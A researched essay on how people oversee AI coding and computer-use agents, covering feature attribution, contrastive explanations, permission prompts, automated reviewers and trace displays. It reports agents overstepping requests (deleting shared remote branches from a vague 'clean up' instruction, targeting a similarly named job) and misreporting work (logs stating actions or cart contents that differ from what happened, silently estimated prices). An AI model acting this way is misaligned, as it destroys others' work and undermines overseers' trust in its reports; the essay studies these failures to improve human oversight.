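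The researchers had expected explanations of correct bug labels to be better than those of correct non-bug labels. Bug reports have recognisable signs, such as an error message, and they thought the model might label an issue a non-bug merely because it lacked them. They found no significant difference between the two sets of explanations.

Explanations of wrong labels generally got lower ratings, but about a fifth of them still averaged above 3 out of 4. Raters tended to be fairly satisfied with the explanation when the model had called a non-bug a bug, and much less satisfied when it had called a bug a non-bug. If the logout after a password reset is deliberate, the agent has made the first kind of mistake, which raters found more convincing. However, the statistical model behind this comparison explained only 7% of the variation in ratings, so the pattern is only tentative.

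The raters often disagreed. Two judged all ten highlighted items, whereas the third gave more weight to the top few, and one rater's scores showed no difference between LIME and SHAP. The raters scored only the quality of the explanations and didn't have to accept or change any labels, so their scores don't show whether the explanations would have led to better decisions.

### Data scientists who missed the faults

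Data scientists would be the ones using feature attribution to repair a classifier. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched eleven of them examine a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP charts. The other six had a generalised additive model, which is easy to plot because it adds up a separate contribution from each input.

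The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of them, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. For one problem, the researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average for the whole dataset. This produced an obvious spike in the predictions at age 38, but only four of the eleven participants questioned it. Another participant noticed the spike but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

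Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the true charts, but the two groups did not detectably differ in how ready they considered it for deployment.

Both studies used tables of numbers and categories, and people may spot an absurd word in a ticket more easily than an odd spike in a chart. But the problem does not seem confined to these two tools. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted similar tools.

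### When a language model assigns the label

IssueTAG's classifier could not explain its own decisions, so Softtech had to add explanations with a separate method, LIME. An agent built on a language model can write the label and the explanation in the same reply. It can quote the sentence it relied on, name the runner-up label and point out missing information, none of which appeared in Softtech's lists of six words. But LIME computes its scores from how the classifier responds to altered text, and the agent's explanation of itself is not based on any comparable test. For example, the agent may write that a security rule would change its label without ever having tested that prediction.

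LIME can also be applied to a language model, but it would be slow. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies per explanation. This took under three seconds for a random forest, a fairly simple classifier, but explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. If a language model needed one second per copy, 5,000 calls in a row would take 83 minutes. Some language models also return a label without a probability, and may give different labels for the same ticket.

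A reviewer with a particular doubt can run a much smaller test by having the agent classify the password ticket ten times as it stands and ten times with an added sentence, such as "Our security rules end all sessions after a reset". If the agent answers "bug" all ten times without the sentence and only twice with it, the missing fact clearly affects the label. The first ten answers also give a rough idea of how close the agent came to choosing another label, and are firmer evidence of this than the agent's stated confidence. They don't show that the label is correct, since an agent can give the same wrong answer ten times.

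### Why word weights do not explain a sequence of actions

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula and colleagues compare feature attribution on a text classifier with a different way of explaining agent runs. They tested LIME and SHAP on job advertisements, and the scores were fairly stable and made sense. "Software" counted towards an IT job, "accounting" counted against one, and the ambiguous word "development" had almost no effect.

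For the agent runs, they collected traces from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One consists of 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking or cancelling a flight, and the other of 33 tasks that require finding information on the web. A separate language model, GPT-5, read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded. It applied six rubrics, which are written criteria for good behaviour, and flagged every one that the agent had violated. The airline runs gave these results:

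| Rubric violated | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Acting in line with the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Following a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |
| Noticing and recovering from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Choosing the right tool | 26% | 29% |
| Calling tools correctly | 32% | 45% |

An agent loses track of the state when, for instance, it keeps working from booking details that have changed. Runs flagged for this succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without the flag. The paper describes this relative drop as a 49% reduction in the probability of success. Losing track may not be the cause of the drop, since a difficult task could make an agent both lose track and fail.

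Some of the other flags would mislead a reviewer in the same way as a sensible-looking word list for a wrong label. GPT-5's flag for failing to recover from an error was just as common in successful runs as in failed ones, yet a reviewer may take it as the reason a run failed. The flag for incorrect tool calls was more common in successful runs than in failed ones.

The numbers are small and not entirely consistent. The percentages for the airline tasks imply 31 successful runs, but the paper reports 28 elsewhere. Only two of the web runs succeeded, so comparing them with the failed web runs shows little.

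Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from the six flags whether an airline run would succeed, then used SHAP to score the flags rather than the text that the agent read. The flag for acting in line with the user's goal ranked first, followed by those for keeping track of the state and calling tools correctly. The paper's finding that attribution can't locate the fault in a particular run is based on this ranking. But the comparison between SHAP and the rubrics favours the rubrics, because GPT-5 read whole traces while SHAP had only six yes-or-no values per run. The researchers also did not test whether the flags identified the true cause of a failure or helped a human reviewer.

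The experiment is therefore weak evidence that feature attribution cannot explain an agent's run, but the way the method works gives better reasons to think so. LIME and SHAP compare a classifier's outputs for the same label across many altered inputs. If we remove "resetting" from the password ticket, the agent may search the code for different words, open different files and never reach the check that determines when a session expires. There would then be no corresponding edit to compare with the original. The method would measure the word's effect on the whole run, which does not explain why the agent made a particular edit.

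We could instead hold everything before the edit fixed and score the words in the model's input at that step. By then the input includes the files the agent has opened and the results of its commands, which may matter more than the ticket. The scores might show that one line of the session code strongly influenced the edit. But they can't show that the agent never opened the code that handles password resets, because text the agent hasn't read gets no score. A reviewer can check the trace to see which files the agent opened.

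## Explaining an action before it is carried out

A reviewer who must approve an action in advance can prevent harm, but has to judge something that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the remote branches, which are on a server that the whole team uses, picked out those whose names matched a pattern and moved to delete them. Anthropic objects that the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches on their own computer.

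### What the reviewer needs to know

If the agent had stopped to ask for approval and shown only the delete command and 14 branch names, the reviewer might not have known whether to approve. A reviewer also needs to know what the action will do, whether anyone can undo it, which instruction authorises it, and why the agent prefers it to an alternative.

A command's effect often depends on facts outside the command. Deleting a branch removes little more than a name if its commits (its saved changes) are already part of the main branch, but it may destroy a colleague's unfinished work if they aren't. The agent may also be wrong about these facts. Anthropic lists an agent's mistaken belief that a branch is its own as one cause of dangerous actions. An explanation should therefore include what the agent looked up, such as who last worked on each branch, as well as what it assumed.

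Whether anyone can undo the deletion depends mainly on whether another copy of the commits exists. This determines how sure the reviewer needs to be. In the earlier merge problem, a wrong approval lost 3 points and the reviewer had to be more than 75% sure. If a wrong approval loses L points instead, and the other scores stay the same, approving is the better choice only if the chance p that the action is right meets the condition

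p > L / (1 + L)

The reviewer needs to be more than 50% sure if a mistake is easy to undo and L is 1, but more than 99% sure if the mistake would destroy a month of someone's work and L is 99.

Anthropic's automated checks treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The user had authorised cancelling a job but had not named it. A reviewer can spot such a gap more easily if the explanation quotes the instruction next to the proposed action.

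An explanation that covers all four points might read:

> This deletes 14 branches from the team's server. Eleven are already part of the main branch, so deleting them loses no work. Three contain commits that I found nowhere else, and two of those are other people's. You asked me to "clean up old branches" and did not mention the server. I chose remote branches because you have no old local ones. I could delete only the eleven instead.

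With this explanation, the reviewer can approve eleven deletions and ask about the other three. They might also reply that they meant only local branches, in which case there is nothing to delete.

### Why this action and not another

The idea that an explanation should compare an action with an alternative comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on the subject. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one event, P, happened rather than another, Q. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil.

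The right answer depends on the foil, the alternative that the person asking has in mind. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, an agent might explain that it chose certain remote branches because nobody had changed them for 90 days. This explains why it chose them over newer branches, but not why it chose them over equally old local ones, or why it set out to delete them without first showing the user a list.

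Lipton argues that contrastive explanations are usually easier to give than complete ones, because they only need to cite the difference between the fact and the foil. A program can explain why it labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider by pointing out that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its eyes or wings. But the fact and the foil must have largely similar histories, or there is no obvious place to start comparing them. Deleting remote branches and deleting local ones are easy to compare because both follow from the same request.

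A reviewer who has to approve an action is choosing between that action and something else, so a contrastive explanation (why this action rather than another) suits them. Some philosophers deny that every "why" question has a foil, meaning an alternative it asks about. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people sometimes just want to know how something came about, typically out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions when something surprises them.

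It is hard for an agent to know which alternative, or foil, the reviewer has in mind. Miller reports that people are good at inferring an unstated foil from cues such as language and tone. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) found no earlier research on how closely the foils that language models infer from a question match those that people infer. An agent seeking approval has even less information, because the reviewer has not yet asked anything.

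One solution is to predict the foil, the alternative that the person has in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. An AI recommended pilates for one character, a woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. One group saw all the reasons for pilates, while another saw why pilates was better than resistance training, which a separate model had predicted most people would choose.

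People who saw the comparison improved more at making such choices on their own, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. Predicted foils led to more learning than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was only marginally significant. The participants were laypeople, and the experiment measured only short-term learning. The results suggest that contrastive explanations may help an agent's reviewer more with later approvals than with the current one.

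Miller also distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which argues that a decision is good without necessarily describing how the agent reached it. A reviewer can often approve an action on its justification alone. If eleven branches are already part of the main branch, deleting them loses no work, regardless of why the agent chose them. Giving a false reason matters more when the reviewer relies on that reason to predict what the agent will do next.

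### A test with BDI agents

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested how long contrastive explanations are and how people react to them. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent chooses actions based on explicit beliefs and goals, which a programmer writes down together with the possible ways of reaching each goal. Software can therefore derive an explanation from the same structure the agent uses to choose.

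In Winikoff's main example, an agent wants coffee. It can use a staff card to get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, get better coffee from a colleague called Ann if she is in her office, or buy good coffee from a shop. It picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to why it took its own card has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee,
- it had its own card,
- a staff card was available,
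- Ann was not in her office,
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's,
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, only two parts of the explanation remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The method removes whatever doesn't help to distinguish the two actions. Either card would have led to kitchen coffee, so the method removes the reasons for choosing the kitchen. It also removes the conditions for earlier steps, on the assumption that the person asking found nothing odd about them.

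If the question doesn't name a foil, the software combines the answers for every action that the agent could have taken instead:

E(X / ?) = the union of E(X / f) over all valid foils f

E(X / f) is the set of reasons for doing X rather than the foil f. The explanation includes every reason that matters for at least one foil, so it is usually longer than an explanation for one named foil.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal structures and compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed about the same, however long the full one became.

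He then recruited people online to read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. He randomly assigned participants to get full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. He kept 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants rated their trust in each system and said whether they thought it had done the right thing. Those who got explanations also rated the quality and level of detail of the explanations, and how well they understood the system. Finally, all participants compared full and contrastive explanations side by side.

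Median trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was as follows:

| System | Contrastive explanation | Full explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

Elsewhere, the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but in either order they are below the medians for no explanation. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who got the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none. Winikoff regards the systems as trustworthy, so the full explanation appears to have done harm. He suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence.

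The other results were mixed. Ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Contrastive explanations improved people's sense of understanding in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041), and one such result in six tests could easily be chance. People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios, preferred full ones in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

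A contrastive explanation can fail when it assumes the wrong foil. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." That would answer someone who wondered why it had not tossed the pancake in the air. Someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, which only the full explanation mentioned. Winikoff advises making sure that the foil matches what the user expected, for example by letting users name it.

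The study provides little evidence on whether contrastive explanations help people reject bad actions. Participants read about simple actions that the system had already taken and did not have to approve or block anything. More than a third had no programming experience. A coding agent built on a language model also has no explicit goal structure from which software could derive its reasons, so the agent would have to write the comparison itself.

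### Single prompts and whole plans

An explanation doesn't help if the reviewer approves the action without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask about single actions, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

The 97% figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. But people do seem to tire of the prompts, since 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Similarly, most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often approved some actions without close review.

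The comparison also doesn't show that the explanations in plans caused the difference, because plans differ from prompts in other ways. A plan covers a whole approach, appears less often than a prompt, and comes when the user can still easily change direction. Users may reject a plan because it has a fault, or because it made them realise they wanted something else. For example, a user who reads a plan to "delete 14 old branches from the server" could reply that they meant local ones. Since users do push back on plans, the comparison suggests that the planning stage is a good time to ask them whether the approach is what they want.

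Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but approving it did not run it.

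Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught the dangerous command they were shown. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the command appeared, and people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

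Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an automated reviewer blocks actions it judges dangerous. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers caught. The comparison does not include how often the testers or the reviewer would have stopped a harmless command, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of its employees' work.

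Anthropic sells Claude Code and was announcing auto mode as the new default, so it had an interest in the result. The project was artificial and testers had none of their own code to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. A catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is worrying even if the true figure at work is twice as high.

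The study didn't test explanations, because it varied only the command. A direct test would show all the testers the same dangerous command and give half of them a line explaining its effect and whether anyone could undo it. More information does not always help a reviewer. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer did worse when it also read the agent's messages and tool results.

### How often to ask

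If a reviewer's attention is limited, an agent should ask questions only where they matter most. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where to place checks to minimize the time a task takes. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Participants typically checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they found the first wrong step, corrected the agent and waited for it to redo the work. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

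The most common fault was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In one case, the agent listed July 4 as the date it had clicked, but the screenshot showed July 9. A reviewer who approves an action based on the agent's description may therefore be approving a different action from the one described.

The model turns the four stages into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

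T[i, j] = cⱼ + P(all correct) · minₖ T[j, k] + Σₘ P(first error at m) · (D + fₘ + R + minₖ T[m−1, k])

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- cⱼ is the time to confirm the result at step j;
- P(all correct) is the product of the agent's chances of getting each step from i + 1 to j right;
- P(first error at m) is the chance that the steps before m are right and step m is wrong;
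- D is the time to inspect each step from i + 1 to m to find the error;
- fₘ is the time to tell the agent how to correct it;
- R is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j;
- minₖ means that the system picks the best next check, k, from that point on.

If everything is right at step j, the task continues from there, or ends if j was the last step. If step m is wrong, the task continues from the step before m. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from every possible starting point. The calculation can leave out fₘ, because someone has to correct each error wherever the checks are.

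For example, take a task with two steps, each with a 90% chance of being right. Confirming takes 10 seconds and inspecting a step takes 3. The expected times below leave out fₘ and the agent's first attempt, which are the same for both schedules.

| Time to redo a step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 53.2 seconds | 49.6 seconds |

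The extra check wastes time if steps are quick to redo but saves time if they are slow. The best number of checks also depends on how reliable the agent is. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step task, checking after nearly every step was best when the agent got no more than 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end was best when it got 99% right.

They tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

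The 13.5% saving would probably be smaller in everyday use, because every run in the comparison contained an error. Participants did only one run without an error, as a separate trial to keep them from always expecting an error. At the reliability the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks would only slow those down.

The model also assumes that users recognise a wrong result when they check it, but most of Anthropic's testers didn't recognise a dangerous command. If each extra prompt also makes people less attentive to the next one, checking has a drawback besides the time it takes, and the best schedule would have fewer checks than the formula gives.

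A more serious problem for approving actions is that the model measures only time. In the model, the agent can fix every error by redoing the work, but if it deletes the only copy of a colleague's commits, redoing the work won't recover them. The check has to come before the deletion, however reliable the agent usually is. Zhou and colleagues leave such mandatory checks to future work. Anthropic promotes auto mode but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

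## Reviewing a completed run from its trace

Developers do much of their reviewing after the agent has finished, when they can see the whole result but usually don't know whether anything went wrong. Without a failed test to start from, they have to decide how much of the trace to read, and reading all of it can take longer than doing the task by hand. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly made spot checks and relied on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything.

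A developer who looks only at the result can miss poor work along the way. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an evaluation in which 10.7% of the successful runs had problems such as blind retries or missing verification. An agent that skips verification may succeed once and fail on the next task.

### Three levels of detail

Suppose the agent's run on the password ticket took 40 steps. The full trace lists every search, every file the agent opened, the edit to the session-expiry check, and the command that ran the tests. A reviewer who reads as far as that command can see that it ran only the session-expiry tests. But no entry records that the agent never tested a password reset, so the reviewer has to expect such a test and notice that it is missing.

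Most steps in a trace don't help a reviewer check the answer. For *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers went through 96 runs of agents that use websites and marked the steps a person would need to verify the result. The average run had about 12 steps, and only three of them were needed. The rest were mostly page loading, scrolling, dead ends and failed attempts.

A summary of the steps is much quicker to read:

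The agent searched the code for the place where sessions end and found the check that determines when a session expires. It changed the check so that users stay logged in, then ran the tests, which all passed.

Every line of the summary agrees with the trace, and a competent developer might have taken the same steps. But the summary leaves out which tests the agent ran and the fact that it never asked whether the logout was deliberate.

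A third format leaves out the order of events. It lists what must be true for the work to be correct and what the agent took for granted, with links to the relevant steps:

> No test in the run resets a password, so the requirement that users stay logged in after a password reset is unchecked (step 38). The existing session tests pass, as required (step 38). The agent assumed that the logout is a fault and not a security measure (step 3).

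The reviewer can now see the untested requirement at once, and anyone who knows that the logout is deliberate can reject the assumption. This format doesn't show how the agent arrived at its edit or what else it tried. Its usefulness also depends on who writes the list. If the only requirement were that the existing tests pass, the reviewer would see just a single tick.

### Three studies of a computer-use agent

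*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared formats like these using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Magentic-UI's standard display describes every action in text, summarizes each group of actions, and keeps screenshots. Participants in all three studies worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

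In the first study, 12 people used the standard display while the agent worked on three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the outcome was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

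The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. In the faulty pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. Participants complained that the text and screenshots were long and repetitive. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have caught with a better display.

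For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. The full trace was always available beside the shorter display.

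| Display | Judged correctly, wrong answers | Judged correctly, all answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 390 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical," one wrote. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows the plan but not how well the agent carried out each step. For the aquarium, it might show that the agent looked up prices and multiplied them, but not that one price was a guess.

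The figures are weak evidence for ranking the displays. Each display had its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. Each percentage for wrong answers is also based on only about 23 judgements. The list of requirements took the longest to use, and some participants couldn't relate it to what the agent had done. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the text. On average, people disliked the full interface most, but those asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first.

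The third study tested a combined design with 12 new participants. The design kept the full trace and added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the passages and screenshots that supported it. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

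Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new interface, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The paper's other averages make it possible to work out where those two came from:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
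| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't help people catch more errors. People using it who caught an error did so about 15% faster, although the 95% interval includes zero (Hedges' g from −1.54 to 0.12). Those who missed an error were more confident in their mistake, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88).

Part of the added confidence may have come from the ticks. The researchers wrote the list by hand from the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a column of ticks is reassuring because it is so visible. They also note that many participants did the task themselves in their browser, which may have made the measured difference between the two interfaces smaller than it would be in everyday use, when people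 put in less effort.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers have the same difficulty with code, even when they can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automated tests but violated a requirement. In the remaining two, the code failed the tests and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants had to pass the tests before moving on, but the researchers had told them the tests covered only basic functions.

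Participants readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but when it was silent they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The tests passed in these tasks just as they did in tasks with correct code, so participants had little reason to treat the two differently. After adjusting for task length, they typed and moved the cursor about the same amount in both, and neither their heart rate nor their breathing differed reliably. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

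Few of the misses came from not checking at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task with a silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect by another route, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop is between participants who checked something and those whose check could reveal the defect. One task was to add up a customer's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Similarly, the password case needs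 a test that resets a password and then looks for the session, since rerunning the session tests would show nothing new.

Participants who knew Python better fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, and less experienced programmers weren't less confident to match their lower success rate. Participants also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect as on tasks where they didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8), and spent more of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the fix.

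A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the decline may be much smaller than it looks.

Most participants in the study were willing to check but needed to know what the passing tests didn't cover, so a useful account of a run would have to include that information. The study didn't compare explanations, though, and its small tasks produced nothing like a 40-step trace.

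### What developers read on real issues

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use the coding agent Cursor on 33 open issues in projects they had already contributed to. The developers followed the agent live after 84% of their prompts, and after 23% they did not check its changes or explanations any further. When a response included code changes, they read the diff 67% of the time and the agent's explanation only 31% of the time. They also ranked detailed explanations of code changes as the agent's least important feature.

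This preference makes sense for people who know the code. A diff shows the change, while an explanation adds claims that they would have to check against the diff. Several developers also found the explanations too long. One overlooked a link in a response and searched the web for the same page. But a diff alone would not show the missing test in the password case.

Developers can also keep the trace short by giving the agent smaller tasks. Those who handed over a whole issue succeeded in 38% of cases, compared with 83% for those who split it into parts and reviewed each one. These rates don't quite fit the paper's total of 16 successes in 29 issues, and the issues differed in difficulty. Success meant that the developer was satisfied with the patch, and in *Looks Fine to Me* people were often satisfied with faulty code.

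The sessions took place in early 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much weaker model than current ones. Most of the developers were new to Cursor, and a researcher was watching. These conditions probably made them follow the agent more closely than they would today. The three who had used Cursor before read explanations after only 18% of code changes, compared with 35% for the others.

### Going back to an earlier step

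A reviewer who finds a mistake halfway through a run usually has two poor options. They can add a correction at the end of the conversation, where the agent has already built on the mistake, or start again and lose the good work that came before it. VibeTrace, a tool that Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Watching to Steering*, lets them fork the run instead. It works as follows:

1. VibeTrace draws the run as a graph, with one node for each action and failed actions in red.
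2. The user selects a node from before the mistake and writes a correction.
3. The agent continues from that node along a new branch and keeps the earlier steps.
4. The old branch stays visible in grey, so the user can compare the two.

One person in the evaluation asked for a web page that suggests meals. The agent built it in a visual style he didn't want, without asking first. He forked the run just before the agent started building, which kept their earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to agree on the design with him before building. On the new branch, the agent asked several questions and produced a page closer to what he wanted.

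In the password case, a reviewer could fork the run just before the edit and add that the logout is a security measure. But forking wouldn't restore anything the old branch had deleted from the team's server.

Yan and colleagues compared VibeTrace's graph with the ordinary text log of OpenCode, the coding agent they built it on. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real runs, five with the graph and five with the log. They had to identify what the agent had done, where an error lay or what had caused it. They answered 95% correctly in an average of 44 seconds with the graph, and 76% in 100 seconds with the log.

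These are large gains, but the test was easier than an ordinary review because each question told participants what to look for. A reviewer may not know there is anything to find. Red nodes help reviewers locate a failed command, but they don't help with the missing reset test, which has no node.

The comparison also didn't include forking. Eight other people tried the whole system and rated its usability highly, but they had no alternative to compare it with. In a separate benchmark, the researchers simulated the user. Whenever the agent's code failed the benchmark's tests, the system forked the run and added a stock hint to look more carefully for the root cause. No reviewer had to notice that something was wrong, which is the part reviewers find hardest.

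A graph also helped in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 20 regular users of agents to review runs that contained errors. They understood the runs better and found more errors with a graph of the completed work than without one. This is compatible with the flowchart's poor result with Magentic-UI, because that study compared the flowchart with other summaries, not with no summary. Even with the graph, participants succeeded mainly when they checked it against other evidence, such as the output.

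### Why a readable account can reduce checking

Overreliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong. A readable account can contribute to it by making reviewers feel that they have already checked the work. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some people judged whether the plan was sensible but never examined how the agent carried it out. Others were reassured that evidence existed and didn't open all the screenshots. Many checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

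The earlier merge problem helps to show why a sensible-looking process is weak evidence. There, 70% of patches were correct, and merging made sense only if the chance was above 75%. Suppose a sensible-looking summary accompanies 95% of correct patches and 90% of faulty ones, because the same model writes both. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a patch with such a summary is correct is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.71

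The summary has raised the chance by about one percentage point, so the reviewer should still not merge without further evidence.

Reading less is sometimes reasonable, though. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that he would check more if the stakes were higher. If a patch is easy to revert, a quick look at a summary may be enough. The danger is that people check less because the account is convincing, even though the stakes haven't changed.

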